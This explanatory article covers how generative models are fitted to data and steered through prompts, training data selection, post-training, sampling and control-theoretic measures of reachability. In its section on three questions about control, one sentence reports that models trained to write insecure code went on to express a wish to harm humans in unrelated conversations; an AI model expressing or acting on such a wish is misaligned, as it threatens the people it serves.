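# How far pre-trained generative models can be steered

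## What does it mean to fit a generative model to data, and what does it mean to steer one?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of examples, such as web pages or photographs, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Generative models include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text, and programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers usually build generative models in two steps. Pre-training fits the model to a very large dataset, and post-training then adjusts the fitted model so that it answers questions, follows instructions or keeps to a certain manner. OpenAI used this approach in 2018 for its first GPT model, which was built on the transformer, the network design that most language models now use.

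Steering a model means deliberately changing the probability distribution of its outputs. A user can do this through the input. Someone with access to the running network can alter its internal activity, and a developer can retrain its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. All three methods change this distribution, so it helps to know how it came about.

### A distribution over texts

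*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines a generative model as a family of probability distributions $p_\theta(x)$, one for each setting of the weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a whole text or image. Training picks a setting that brings $p_\theta$ close to $p_{\text{data}}$, the unknown distribution that the training examples came from. Generating an output means drawing a sample from $p_\theta$.

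No computer could store a probability for every possible text, so a language model works piece by piece. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

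Take the sentence "The soup is cold", with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Penalty ($-\ln p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The | soup | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The soup | is | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| The soup is | cold | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The product is three in a million. The last column holds the penalty for each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The penalty is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. The average penalty over the dataset is the cross-entropy, and pre-training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, minimizing the total penalty is the same as maximizing the dataset's probability under the model, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

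Probabilities must add up to one, so the model cannot raise the probability of "cold" without lowering that of another word. Suppose that in the training texts "hot" follows "The soup is" 80% of the time and "cold" the other 20%. A model that gives each word 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "hot" 95% and "cold" 5% has an average penalty of 0.64, because the penalty is large each time "cold" appears. The lowest possible average is 0.50, which the model reaches only when it gives "hot" 80% and "cold" 20%.

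That remaining 0.50 is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that no model can remove. Whatever a model pays on top of it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x) \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier a text is under the data than under the model, averaged over texts drawn from the data. It is 0.19 for the model that splits its probability evenly and 0.14 for the model that gives "hot" 95%. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (*Generative Models*, 2026). The entropy of the data does not depend on the weights, so the weights that minimise the KL divergence also maximise the likelihood.

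Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the measure becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that occurs in the data. Giving probability to things that never occur raises the measure much less, and only because it leaves less probability for real texts. Pre-training therefore pushes a model to cover everything in its dataset, including the rare and strange examples.

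A perfectly fitted model therefore copies its data faithfully, including the faults. If 3% of the pages that give the date of some battle get it wrong, the model gets it wrong in 3% of its samples of such pages. A dialect that appears in one document out of 100,000 appears in one sample out of 100,000. The cross-entropy depends on how often a sentence occurs, not on whether it is true, kind or well written. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the false and toxic outputs of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, partly to its being trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do the user's task. Real models fall short of a perfect fit, but that is the goal of the training.

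Many image models learn a distribution over pictures by another method, called diffusion. Training starts from a real picture and adds random noise in steps until only noise is left. The network takes a noisy version and learns to estimate what to remove, and the loss is the squared error of its estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so that rough shapes come first and fine detail last. Lai and colleagues explain that this process can be controlled, because a guidance term added at each step can push the half-formed picture towards a written description.

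### What a prompt does to a base model

A base model is one that has been pre-trained but not post-trained. A prompt $c$ turns its distribution over all texts into a conditional one, $p_\theta(x \mid c)$. For a language model, this means taking all the documents the model could produce, keeping only those that begin with the prompt, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, and sampling from the result. Prompting doesn't change the weights or the relative odds of any two continuations of that prompt.

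So a base model continues a request as it would the start of any other document. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, gives an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well continue with similar requests about climate change and then the big bang. Leike explains in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 treats the prompt as text on a random web page and guesses at the pattern. The output is quite reasonable as a prediction, because on the web a bare line like this probably appears in a list of similar lines more often than above a good answer.

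A good way to get an explanation from a base model is to write the opening of a document that would contain one, which works better than asking for it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) tries to get a base model to write like a particular Reddit user without giving it instructions. The prompt is the thread itself, with its title, opening post and replies under their usernames, and it ends right after the name of the user whose reply is wanted. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also avoids relying on instructions when it looks for traces of a helpful character in base models, and uses unfinished sentences such as "My job is to".

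The same trick produces a crude chatbot. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers format the input as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's next turn. One early version began the input with fourteen sample conversations, all showing a helpful Assistant. As Marks and colleagues stress, the model is still predicting text, and the dialogue only makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

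### From base model to assistant

Besides prompting a model, developers train it further. The stages of training are easiest to see in the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, academic papers and code.

Midtraining, the next stage, keeps the next-token objective but moves to chosen documents, in this case 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Developers normally keep some general text in the mixture, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025). In that paper's experiments on a model with a billion weights, a midtraining mixture with 20% code lowered the cross-entropy on Python code, measured after fine-tuning,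 from 2.17 to 1.89. A mixture with mathematics in place of the code left it at 2.17, so the improvement depended on the choice of documents. The Olmo mixture also contains worked reasoning and instructions paired with answers. A model trained this way is probably less prone than GPT-3 to answer a request with more requests, even before post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training, still with a cross-entropy loss, on example responses that the model should imitate. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents this training for the small OLMo 2 model, where only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to produce answers but isn't trained to predict the user's questions.

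In preference optimisation, people or other models pick the better of two responses, and training raises its probability relative to the worse one. OpenAI did this indirectly for InstructGPT, its 2022 successor to GPT-3. It first trained a second model to predict the human rankings, then used that model's scores as a reward. The Olmo models' training adjusts the probabilities more directly, using the pairs themselves.

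Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without example answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check identifies the correct ones, and training makes those more probable. KL divergence is often used here again, as a penalty that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself; the OLMo 2 run gave it a weight of 0.01. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that the training texts in supervised fine-tuning, and usually in preference optimisation, come from another source, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. An answer that never appears among the model's attempts therefore cannot be rewarded.

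Post-training is a much smaller part of training than pre-training. OpenAI said it used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into pre-training GPT-3. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for everything up to the finished base model and about 9 days for post-training, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. These durations are not directly comparable, because the 9 days are calendar time and include repeated runs to find good settings.

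### Three questions about control

People who ask whether someone can steer a model may be asking whether steering can produce the wanted output at all, how reliably and exactly it does so, or whether behaviour instilled by training holds in situations unlike those in the training data. We can infer very little about the other two questions from an answer to one.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, give a neat way to pull reach and reliability apart. A user's disappointment is the gap between the best conceivable output and the output the user actually got. They split it in two:

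$$\underbrace{r^*_{\text{all}} - r^*_{\text{model}}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{user}}}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Here $r^*_{\text{all}}$ is the value to the user of the best possible output, $r^*_{\text{model}}$ the value of the best output the model can produce, and $r_{\text{user}}$ the value of the output the user ended up with. A model that can only draw one picture has no steerability gap but is useless. More often, a model can produce good outputs but users struggle to get them. Vafa and colleagues took pictures generated by ten image models and asked people to reproduce them by prompting the same model, with five tries each. The model had already produced the target picture, yet independent raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. Matching a given picture is a hard test, since someone who wants a watercolour fox would be happy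 with many different ones. Still, the results show that users often can't get an image that the model is able to produce.

Behaviour learned in training may not hold for the new examples users bring, because training covers only a finite set. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that retraining alone can never guarantee behaviour, because what counts as correct depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training run can list all of these in advance. Their argument about guarantees is sound, but only experiments can measure how often a trained model does the right thing in a case nobody listed. Training can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code.

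### What a model can do and what it tends to do

GPT-3 tended to answer a request, such as one to explain the moon landing, with more requests, even though it may have been able to comply. OpenAI said its post-training "unlocks" abilities that the model already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. In one result that fits this description well, human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to have been more capable, but it was far more likely to do what the raters had asked. The comparison used everyday requests from customers, and the result might not hold for hard mathematics.

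Drawing the line exactly takes some care. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so in the strict sense it can produce any text whatever, including the proof of any theorem that has one. "Can" only means something with a limit on the number of tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

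$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If it succeeds on only one attempt in a million, its chance in 100 attempts is about 0.01%, and it would need nearly 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance.

Suppose training lifts the success rate on some problem from 10% to 60%. Pass@1 rises sixfold, but pass@100 hardly changes because it was already above 99.99%. The training has changed what the model tends to do. If training instead lifts the rate from one in a million to 1%, pass@100 goes from almost nothing to 63%, and for practical purposes the model can do something new. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "policy reshaping", which improves the model among outputs already within reach, and "effective support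 expansion", which brings new outputs within reach. The boundary between the two depends on the number of attempts one is willing to make, and so on coverage, the probability the model initially gives to good answers.

Averages over many problems can hide the difference. A model that always solves half of a test's problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on pass@1, as does one that solves every problem half the time. With 100 attempts per problem, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores nearly 100%. High values of $k$ also inflate scores wherever guessing works. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing hits the right one within ten attempts 94% of the time. Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this for proofs, but a person with a hundred different answers to a medical question, one of them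 right, is not much better off than before.

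## How does the training data decide what a model can produce, and how well?

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that scores best on some check. Like pass@k, its success depends on how much probability the model assigns to good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much of the data's range a model keeps after next-token training.

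### The coverage principle

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that response $y$ follows prompt $x$ in the data, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability under the fitted model. The model's coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The profile is the share of prompt-response pairs drawn from the data for which the model makes the response at least $N$ times less likely than the data do. A low value is good. For example, if a proof has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.5% under the model, the ratio is 20, so the proof counts as uncovered at $N = 10$ and covered at $N = 100$.

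Good coverage is sufficient for best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues prove that if the fraction of responses uncovered at some level $M$, $\mathrm{Cov}_M$, is at most one half, then $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws bring the success rate to within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the data's own. For example, if 3% of responses are uncovered at $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, 93 draws bring the success rate to within four percentage points of the data's.

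Coverage is also necessary, though in a weaker sense. Suppose a task rewards exactly the responses that the model makes at least $2N$ times less likely than the data do. In $N$ draws, the model produces one of them at most half as often as a single draw from the data does, because $N \times 1/(2N)$ is one half. On this task, best-of-N therefore falls short of a single draw from the data by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Every gap in coverage hurts some task, but many tasks are unaffected, such as proving a theorem when the model misses only one of a hundred possible proofs.

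Cross-entropy can be a poor guide to what a model can produce. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\hat\pi$, while the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is large. The divergence also grows with length because every token adds to it, so a model with a divergence of 0.01 per token has a divergence of 10 over a response of 1,000 tokens. A guarantee based on the divergence $D$ alone requires about $e^{D/\varepsilon}$ draws to get within $\varepsilon$ of the data's success rate. With $D = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $e^{100}$, or roughly $10^{43}$ draws, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful as a prediction.

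Chen and colleagues studied small transformers that learn to find paths through networks of numbered points. When they lengthened the paths from 8 intermediate layers to 16 and 24, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage stayed the same.

In another of their experiments, the KL divergence kept falling during 50,000 steps of training, but coverage improved only until about the middle and then got worse. The model was trained on paths through networks, each with eight layers of four points between start and finish. Most points were dead ends, but two layers offered a choice of two points, so four paths led through. The training examples showed only one of these paths, picked by an odd-or-even rule in 90% of the networks and by the opposite rule in the other 10%. The clue to which rule applied was too well hidden for the model to learn. For large $N$, coverage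 predicted the success of best-of-N better than the divergence did.

In a simplified example with two candidate paths, one model gives each rule's path 50%, and the other gives the common rule's path 90% and the rare rule's path 10%.

| | Even split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Success in one try | 50% | 82% |
| Success within eight tries | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The second model has the lower cross-entropy and is better for producing a single answer. With eight tries it does worse, because it finds the right path on the rare networks only 57% of the time. So a lower pre-training loss does not necessarily mean a better starting point for repeated sampling or reinforcement learning.

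Next-token training usually gives good coverage because its loss is logarithmic. If a model makes a training response $N$ times less likely than it is in the data, its loss on that response is $\ln N$ higher than if it had matched the data. A model that did this often would therefore have a higher average loss than one that fits better. The responses the trained model fails to cover are mostly ones the training set happened to miss.

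If a prompt has two possible responses and one has a true frequency of 1%, a training set of 50 examples has about a 60% chance ($0.99^{50}$) of missing the rare one. In that case, the fitted model gives the rare response zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite, but only 1% of responses are uncovered, at any $N$. With 500 examples, the chance of missing it falls to 0.7%. Chen and colleagues prove a general version, in which the uncovered share shrinks as examples accumulate and doesn't depend directly on the length of the responses. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights matches the data exactly.

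A model can learn only what its training data cover. If 10% of the answers to some kind of question in the data are correct, the model's shortfall on that task can be up to ten times its uncovered share. If none are correct, the theorem gives no guarantee. An uncovered share of 1% is a small loss on average, but a total loss for anyone who wanted an uncovered response.

### Rare things and rare combinations

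Counting the words in an image dataset's captions is an easy way to see how many concepts are rare. *Nightshade* (2023) did this for LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures widely used to train image models. Ten words that people often use in prompts each appeared in 0.07% of the captions on average, and six of them appeared in 0.04% or less. Even when related words were counted, more than 92% of concepts were linked to fewer than 0.2% of the pictures. But 0.04% of 600 million is 240,000 pictures, so a concept can be rare relative to others and still have plenty of examples.

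*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) links a model's performance on a concept to how often the concept occurs in the pre-training data, and reports that improvement requires exponentially more data. But rarity often makes an image unlikely rather than impossible. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) used a few reference pictures to choose the random noise from which generation starts, and the model then drew rare objects correctly.

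Combinations are rarer in training data than their parts. A dataset may hold many dolphins and many thorny plants but almost no thorny dolphins. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how a picture of a thorny dolphin drifts towards an ordinary dolphin and loses its thorns as the model removes noise, even if the model can draw dolphins and thorns separately. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) tackles requests such as a hairy frog on a spotted lizard by comparing the full prompt with a plain one, "A frog and a lizard", to isolate what the adjectives should add. The method still has difficulty with abstract words such as "aura".

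Some objects are common but nearly always look the same in photographs. Advertisers, for example, set watches to 10:10, and image models draw them that way too. In October 2026, Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt specified no time, 67% of the pictures had all three clocks at 10:10. He then asked the 20 current models in the group for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

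| What the request contained | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | (no target) | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words plus a drawn dial | 75% | 2% |

Some current models still fail to draw a clock at the requested time. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time from text alone, but MAI Image 2.5 put every clock at 10:10 whatever the text said. It got all nine pictures right once it was given the drawn dial, so it was already able to draw hands at other angles. The habit of drawing 10:10 isn't always weaker in newer versions. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) varied the requested time over a thousand pictures per model and found 10:10 on 26% of the readable clocks from Flux.1 and on 48% of those from its successor, Flux.2.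 Cazzaniga notes that his test measures the habit but doesn't trace its origin. The advertisements are the most obvious explanation, but nobody outside the companies can check what the commercial models were trained on.

### Choosing and cleaning the text

Developers of language models have little control over how often people write about a subject, but they can choose which pages to keep. Most start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Two open projects set the pattern for filtering it in 2024. DataComp-LM keeps about 1% of the archive, and FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value.

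In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared such sets at fixed compute. They trained the same 1.2-billion-weight model separately on 21 billion tokens from each set and averaged its scores on 12 tests. Training on the DataComp-LM set gave an average of 13.8, compared with 11.8 for FineWeb pages with high educational scores and 8.8 for those with low ones. These averages are low because the model is small and its training was short, but the differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was half a point or less.

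Removing duplicates has a smaller effect, which depends on the method. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) started from FineWeb-Edu, which gave an average score of 51.9. Removing whole documents that nearly matched others lowered the score to 51.5, while cutting only the repeated passages raised it to 52.9. *CuraWeb* (2026) found that leaving in templated, repetitive pages lowered performance. In the same experiments, a learned quality filter did about as well as simple rules but kept twice as much good text.

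Quantity matters because filtering discards data, and a developer with enough computing power runs out of good pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of many sizes repeatedly on each. With little computing power, the unfiltered text was the worst choice, but for models with 330 million weights or more it eventually became the best. These models even improved when given extra documents with the words in random order. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without getting worse at ordinary prose.

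This doesn't extend to text that looks right but is wrong. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if the sentence appears often enough in its training data. They searched for web pages relevant to test questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and found at least ten that supported the correct answer for each one that contradicted it. Such false text seems fairly scarce on the web, at least on those subjects.

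Few developers can act on the result yet. Mohri and colleagues project that the full archive would overtake a filtered version at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. This projection extrapolates a long way from small models. Developers can also favour good text without discarding the rest. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that repeating the better documents more often worked better than a flat cut-off. *Introspective X Training* (2026) kept the weaker text but put a quality label in front of each document. Adding the labelled weaker text helped at every scale, while training on the top tier alone made results worse beyond about $10^{21}$ operations.

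Developers also select documents to shape how a model behaves, and they can remove an ability the same way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from the training data. The stricter the filter, the worse the model became at predicting medical text, but it also became somewhat worse at everything else.

### Rewriting the web

Another way to address the shortage of good pages is to have a language model rewrite poor ones. Niklaus and colleagues had a small model rewrite web pages in four formats, then trained on either the rewritten pages alone or an equal mix of rewritten pages and good web text. Training again used 21 billion tokens in total, and the baseline score was 13.8.

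| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Every mixture scored higher than the best unprocessed web text, but three of the four formats scored no higher than that text when used alone. Rewriting also made bad pages useful, since half good pages and half rewritten bad ones scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone. A larger rewriting model did not improve results. Mathematics problems written by a model with 27 billion weights led to a score of 14.8, half a point lower than the score from problems written by a model with one billion.

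Variety in the training text mattered more than neatness. The model Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2's output made better training text, even though it left about a third of its mathematics solutions incomplete.

Part of the improvement comes from the rewritten text resembling the tests. The table format raised a reading-comprehension score by almost 19 points but lowered scores on everyday common sense. *FineInstructions* (2026) found a similar imbalance after turning a corpus of 300 billion tokens into instructions with answers. Accuracy on MixEval, a collection of questions, rose from 24% to 33%, but the rating on a test of longer conversations rose only from 3.5 to 3.6.

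In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models and avoided this problem by measuring loss on varied human-written text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text. Training only on textbooks that a model had composed from keywords, without a source page, was clearly worse.

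Kang and colleagues put the best proportion of rewritten text at about 30%, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80%. Much of this difference is probably due to how the groups measured performance, since structured text helps models more with test questions than with predicting ordinary prose.

### Outperforming one's demonstrators

If a model imitates its data, it might seem that it could never do better than the people who produced them. For exact imitation there is a simple argument to this effect. Suppose $k$ chess players contribute equally to the data and the model reproduces their mixture. Its expected result $R$ is then the average of theirs:

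$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. Averaging the players' performance can't explain this, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it. The improvement comes from sampling at a low temperature. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ below 1 replaces each probability $p$ by $p^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the most likely options.

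Suppose that in some position the players choose the best move 60% of the time and each of four different mistakes 10% of the time. A model that imitates them faithfully also plays the best move 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises this to 99.7%, because a lower temperature favors the moves that the players choose most often.

Low-temperature sampling helps only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same blunder and 40% play the best move, the same temperature cuts the chance of the best move from 40% to 16%. A low temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps when the most common choice in the data is the right one.

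So a sceptic can reply that the model has averaged out errors and learned nothing that its demonstrators didn't know. That seems correct for the chess example, since a vote among players can't select a sacrifice that none of them ever considers. Even so, the model can be considerably better than any one demonstrator. A player who never makes a careless mistake is stronger than one who makes the usual number, and a model that draws on many people can know more than any one of them without knowing more than all of them together.

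In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources. Skill denoising is the averaging just described. Skill selection means following whichever expert is good at each kind of problem, for instance one player in openings and another in endgames. Skill generalization means combining what different experts know to solve a problem that none of them could solve, and here the sceptic's reply no longer holds. The researchers tested all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model outdo the experts. But an artificial network of facts is very different from the web, so it is hard to say how much of a large model's ability comes from such combination.

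### Training on model output

As generated text spreads online, new models increasingly train on the output of older ones. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, but they disagree on how to define it. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, from any loss of accuracy compared with real data to the disappearance of rare cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term only when a model's errors are significantly larger than those of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

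Rare cases are the most likely to be lost, as the two-outcome example shows. Suppose each new model trains only on 50 samples from the previous one. The response with a frequency of 1% has a 60% chance of disappearing in the first round, and once its probability is zero it can't come back. If it survives, its frequency is at least 2%, and then changes at random each round until one response has replaced the other. Sampling doesn't change the expected frequency, so the average over many such chains stays at 1%. The rare response therefore eventually replaces the common one in 1% of chains and disappears in the other 99%. Larger samples slow this down but don't change these probabilities.

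Fresh real data can bring back a rare response that the model has lost. If 500 of the 5,000 examples in each round come from the original source, the rare response appears among those 500 in 99.3% of rounds. Even 50 real examples would include it in about 40% of rounds, so a lost response would soon return. Consistent with this, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that for bell-shaped distributions the damage from purely synthetic training at first grows with the square of the number of rounds, and that as little as 1% real data changes this pattern. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable without real data, and training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough. A small share may keep rare cases from disappearing but still leave the model less accurate than training on real data would.

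The training method can also delay collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, on the theory that these are likely to be machine-written. Models trained this way could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

Most of these results concern many rounds of training in simplified settings. Kang and colleagues studied a single round with realistic text. Rewritten web pages did no damage at any scale they could foresee, but mixtures with model-composed textbooks showed some of the patterns the theory predicts. A rewritten page still keeps the content of a human one, including its rare facts, while a textbook composed from keywords contains only what the generating model was likely to write. The web now mixes human text with both kinds of generated text. Mohri and colleagues found unfiltered text useful in an archive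 from before 2023, which probably contains little generated text, and they leave open whether later pages would be as useful.

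## How much control do prompts and other inputs give when the weights stay fixed?

Most users of a generative model cannot choose its training data or retrain it, but they can reword the prompt, add examples, or reply to a poor answer and ask again. To study how much control these methods give, researchers have borrowed definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering for keeping machines such as aircraft at chosen settings.

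### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, treat a conversation with a model as a control problem. The conversation starts from an opening prompt $x_0$. The user sends inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots$ from some set $\mathcal{U}$, and a fixed measuring rule turns the model's output at turn $t$ into a value $y_t$, such as its length or a score for formality. The reachable set contains every value that some series of inputs can produce from that opening:

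$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\tilde y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ gives } y_t = \tilde y\}$$

The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening prompt. A single opening can empty this set, so Cheng and colleagues mostly use a looser version, the $\alpha$-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of openings. If three of four possible openings can lead to a five-word sentence, then a length of five words is in the $\alpha$-controllable set for $\alpha = 25\%$.

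Calibration is how closely a model's output matches what the user requests. A model can reach every value and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might write slang when the user requests formal text and formal text when the user requests slang. Both styles are reachable, but the user would have to discover the swap to get the one they want.

To estimate these sets, the toolkit fixes an opening prompt, draws $m$ random series of inputs, runs a conversation with each and records the values. It repeats this for $k$ random opening prompts and keeps only the values that appeared for all of them. Continuous scores must be rounded first. For formality, which runs from 0 to 1, bins of width 0.1 are enough.

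The number of conversations follows from a short calculation. If random inputs produce a value with probability at least $p$, then $m$ conversations all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ bins, the chance of missing any such value is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this chance below $\delta_R$, one needs

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\ln(\delta_R/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

The bound on openings works the same way. A value that fewer than $1-\alpha$ of openings can reach will survive $k$ openings with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. If $\epsilon$ is the amount of error one tolerates in the final set and $\delta_C$ the chance of exceeding it, one needs

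$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The result then holds with probability at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$. With ten bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta_R = 0.001$, the first formula gives 179.6, so each opening needs 180 conversations. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and both other tolerances at 0.05, the second gives 56.9, so the test needs 57 openings. The full test therefore takes 10,260 conversations and gives an overall confidence of about 0.90.

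These formulas hold for any model because they use only the sampled outputs. They also require fairly few samples. In a check on one small model, the first formula required 104 conversations, when about 40 would have been enough.

The second guarantee covers only the mistake of keeping a value that too few openings can reach. A value that 95% of openings can reach belongs in the controllable set for $\alpha = 0.1$, but there is only about a 5% chance that all 57 sampled openings reach it, so the procedure may well drop it. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a variant that avoids this by keeping any value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the sampled openings reached.

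### Results on small models

Cheng and colleagues asked three language models with three or four billion weights to write a story with a given percentage of formality, and a separate classifier scored the result. After each miss, they told the model in the next user message whether its text was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Without examples, none of the models could reach every level of formality within five turns. With five scored examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

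Given examples, Qwen3-4B matched the requested formality mostly by copying the closest example and changing a word or two, with a median error of 0.09. The examples matter because "26% formal" has no agreed meaning, and they show the model roughly how the classifier scores text. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights had no examples, which probably explains part of its poor result. It missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.33 between two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1.

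Feedback helped less than one might expect. The models often overshot, going from too formal to too informal, even though the feedback gave the exact size of each error.

Performance on one task did not reliably predict performance on another. Qwen3-4B produced odd and even numbers perfectly on request. But on writing a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, its controllable set covered only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-4B often resorted to stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox, though long averages are hard for people too.

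Cheng and colleagues asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects of 80 different types on a white background, and counted the objects with an automatic detector. The best model, FLUX-s, was off by 3.52 objects on average for the typical object type, while random counts would be off by about 7. FLUX-s drew more objects when the prompt specified more, with a correlation above 0.9, so a user could influence the number but not set it. Prompts had less influence on colour saturation. FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, produced every level of saturation, but the correlation with the requested level was below 0.1.

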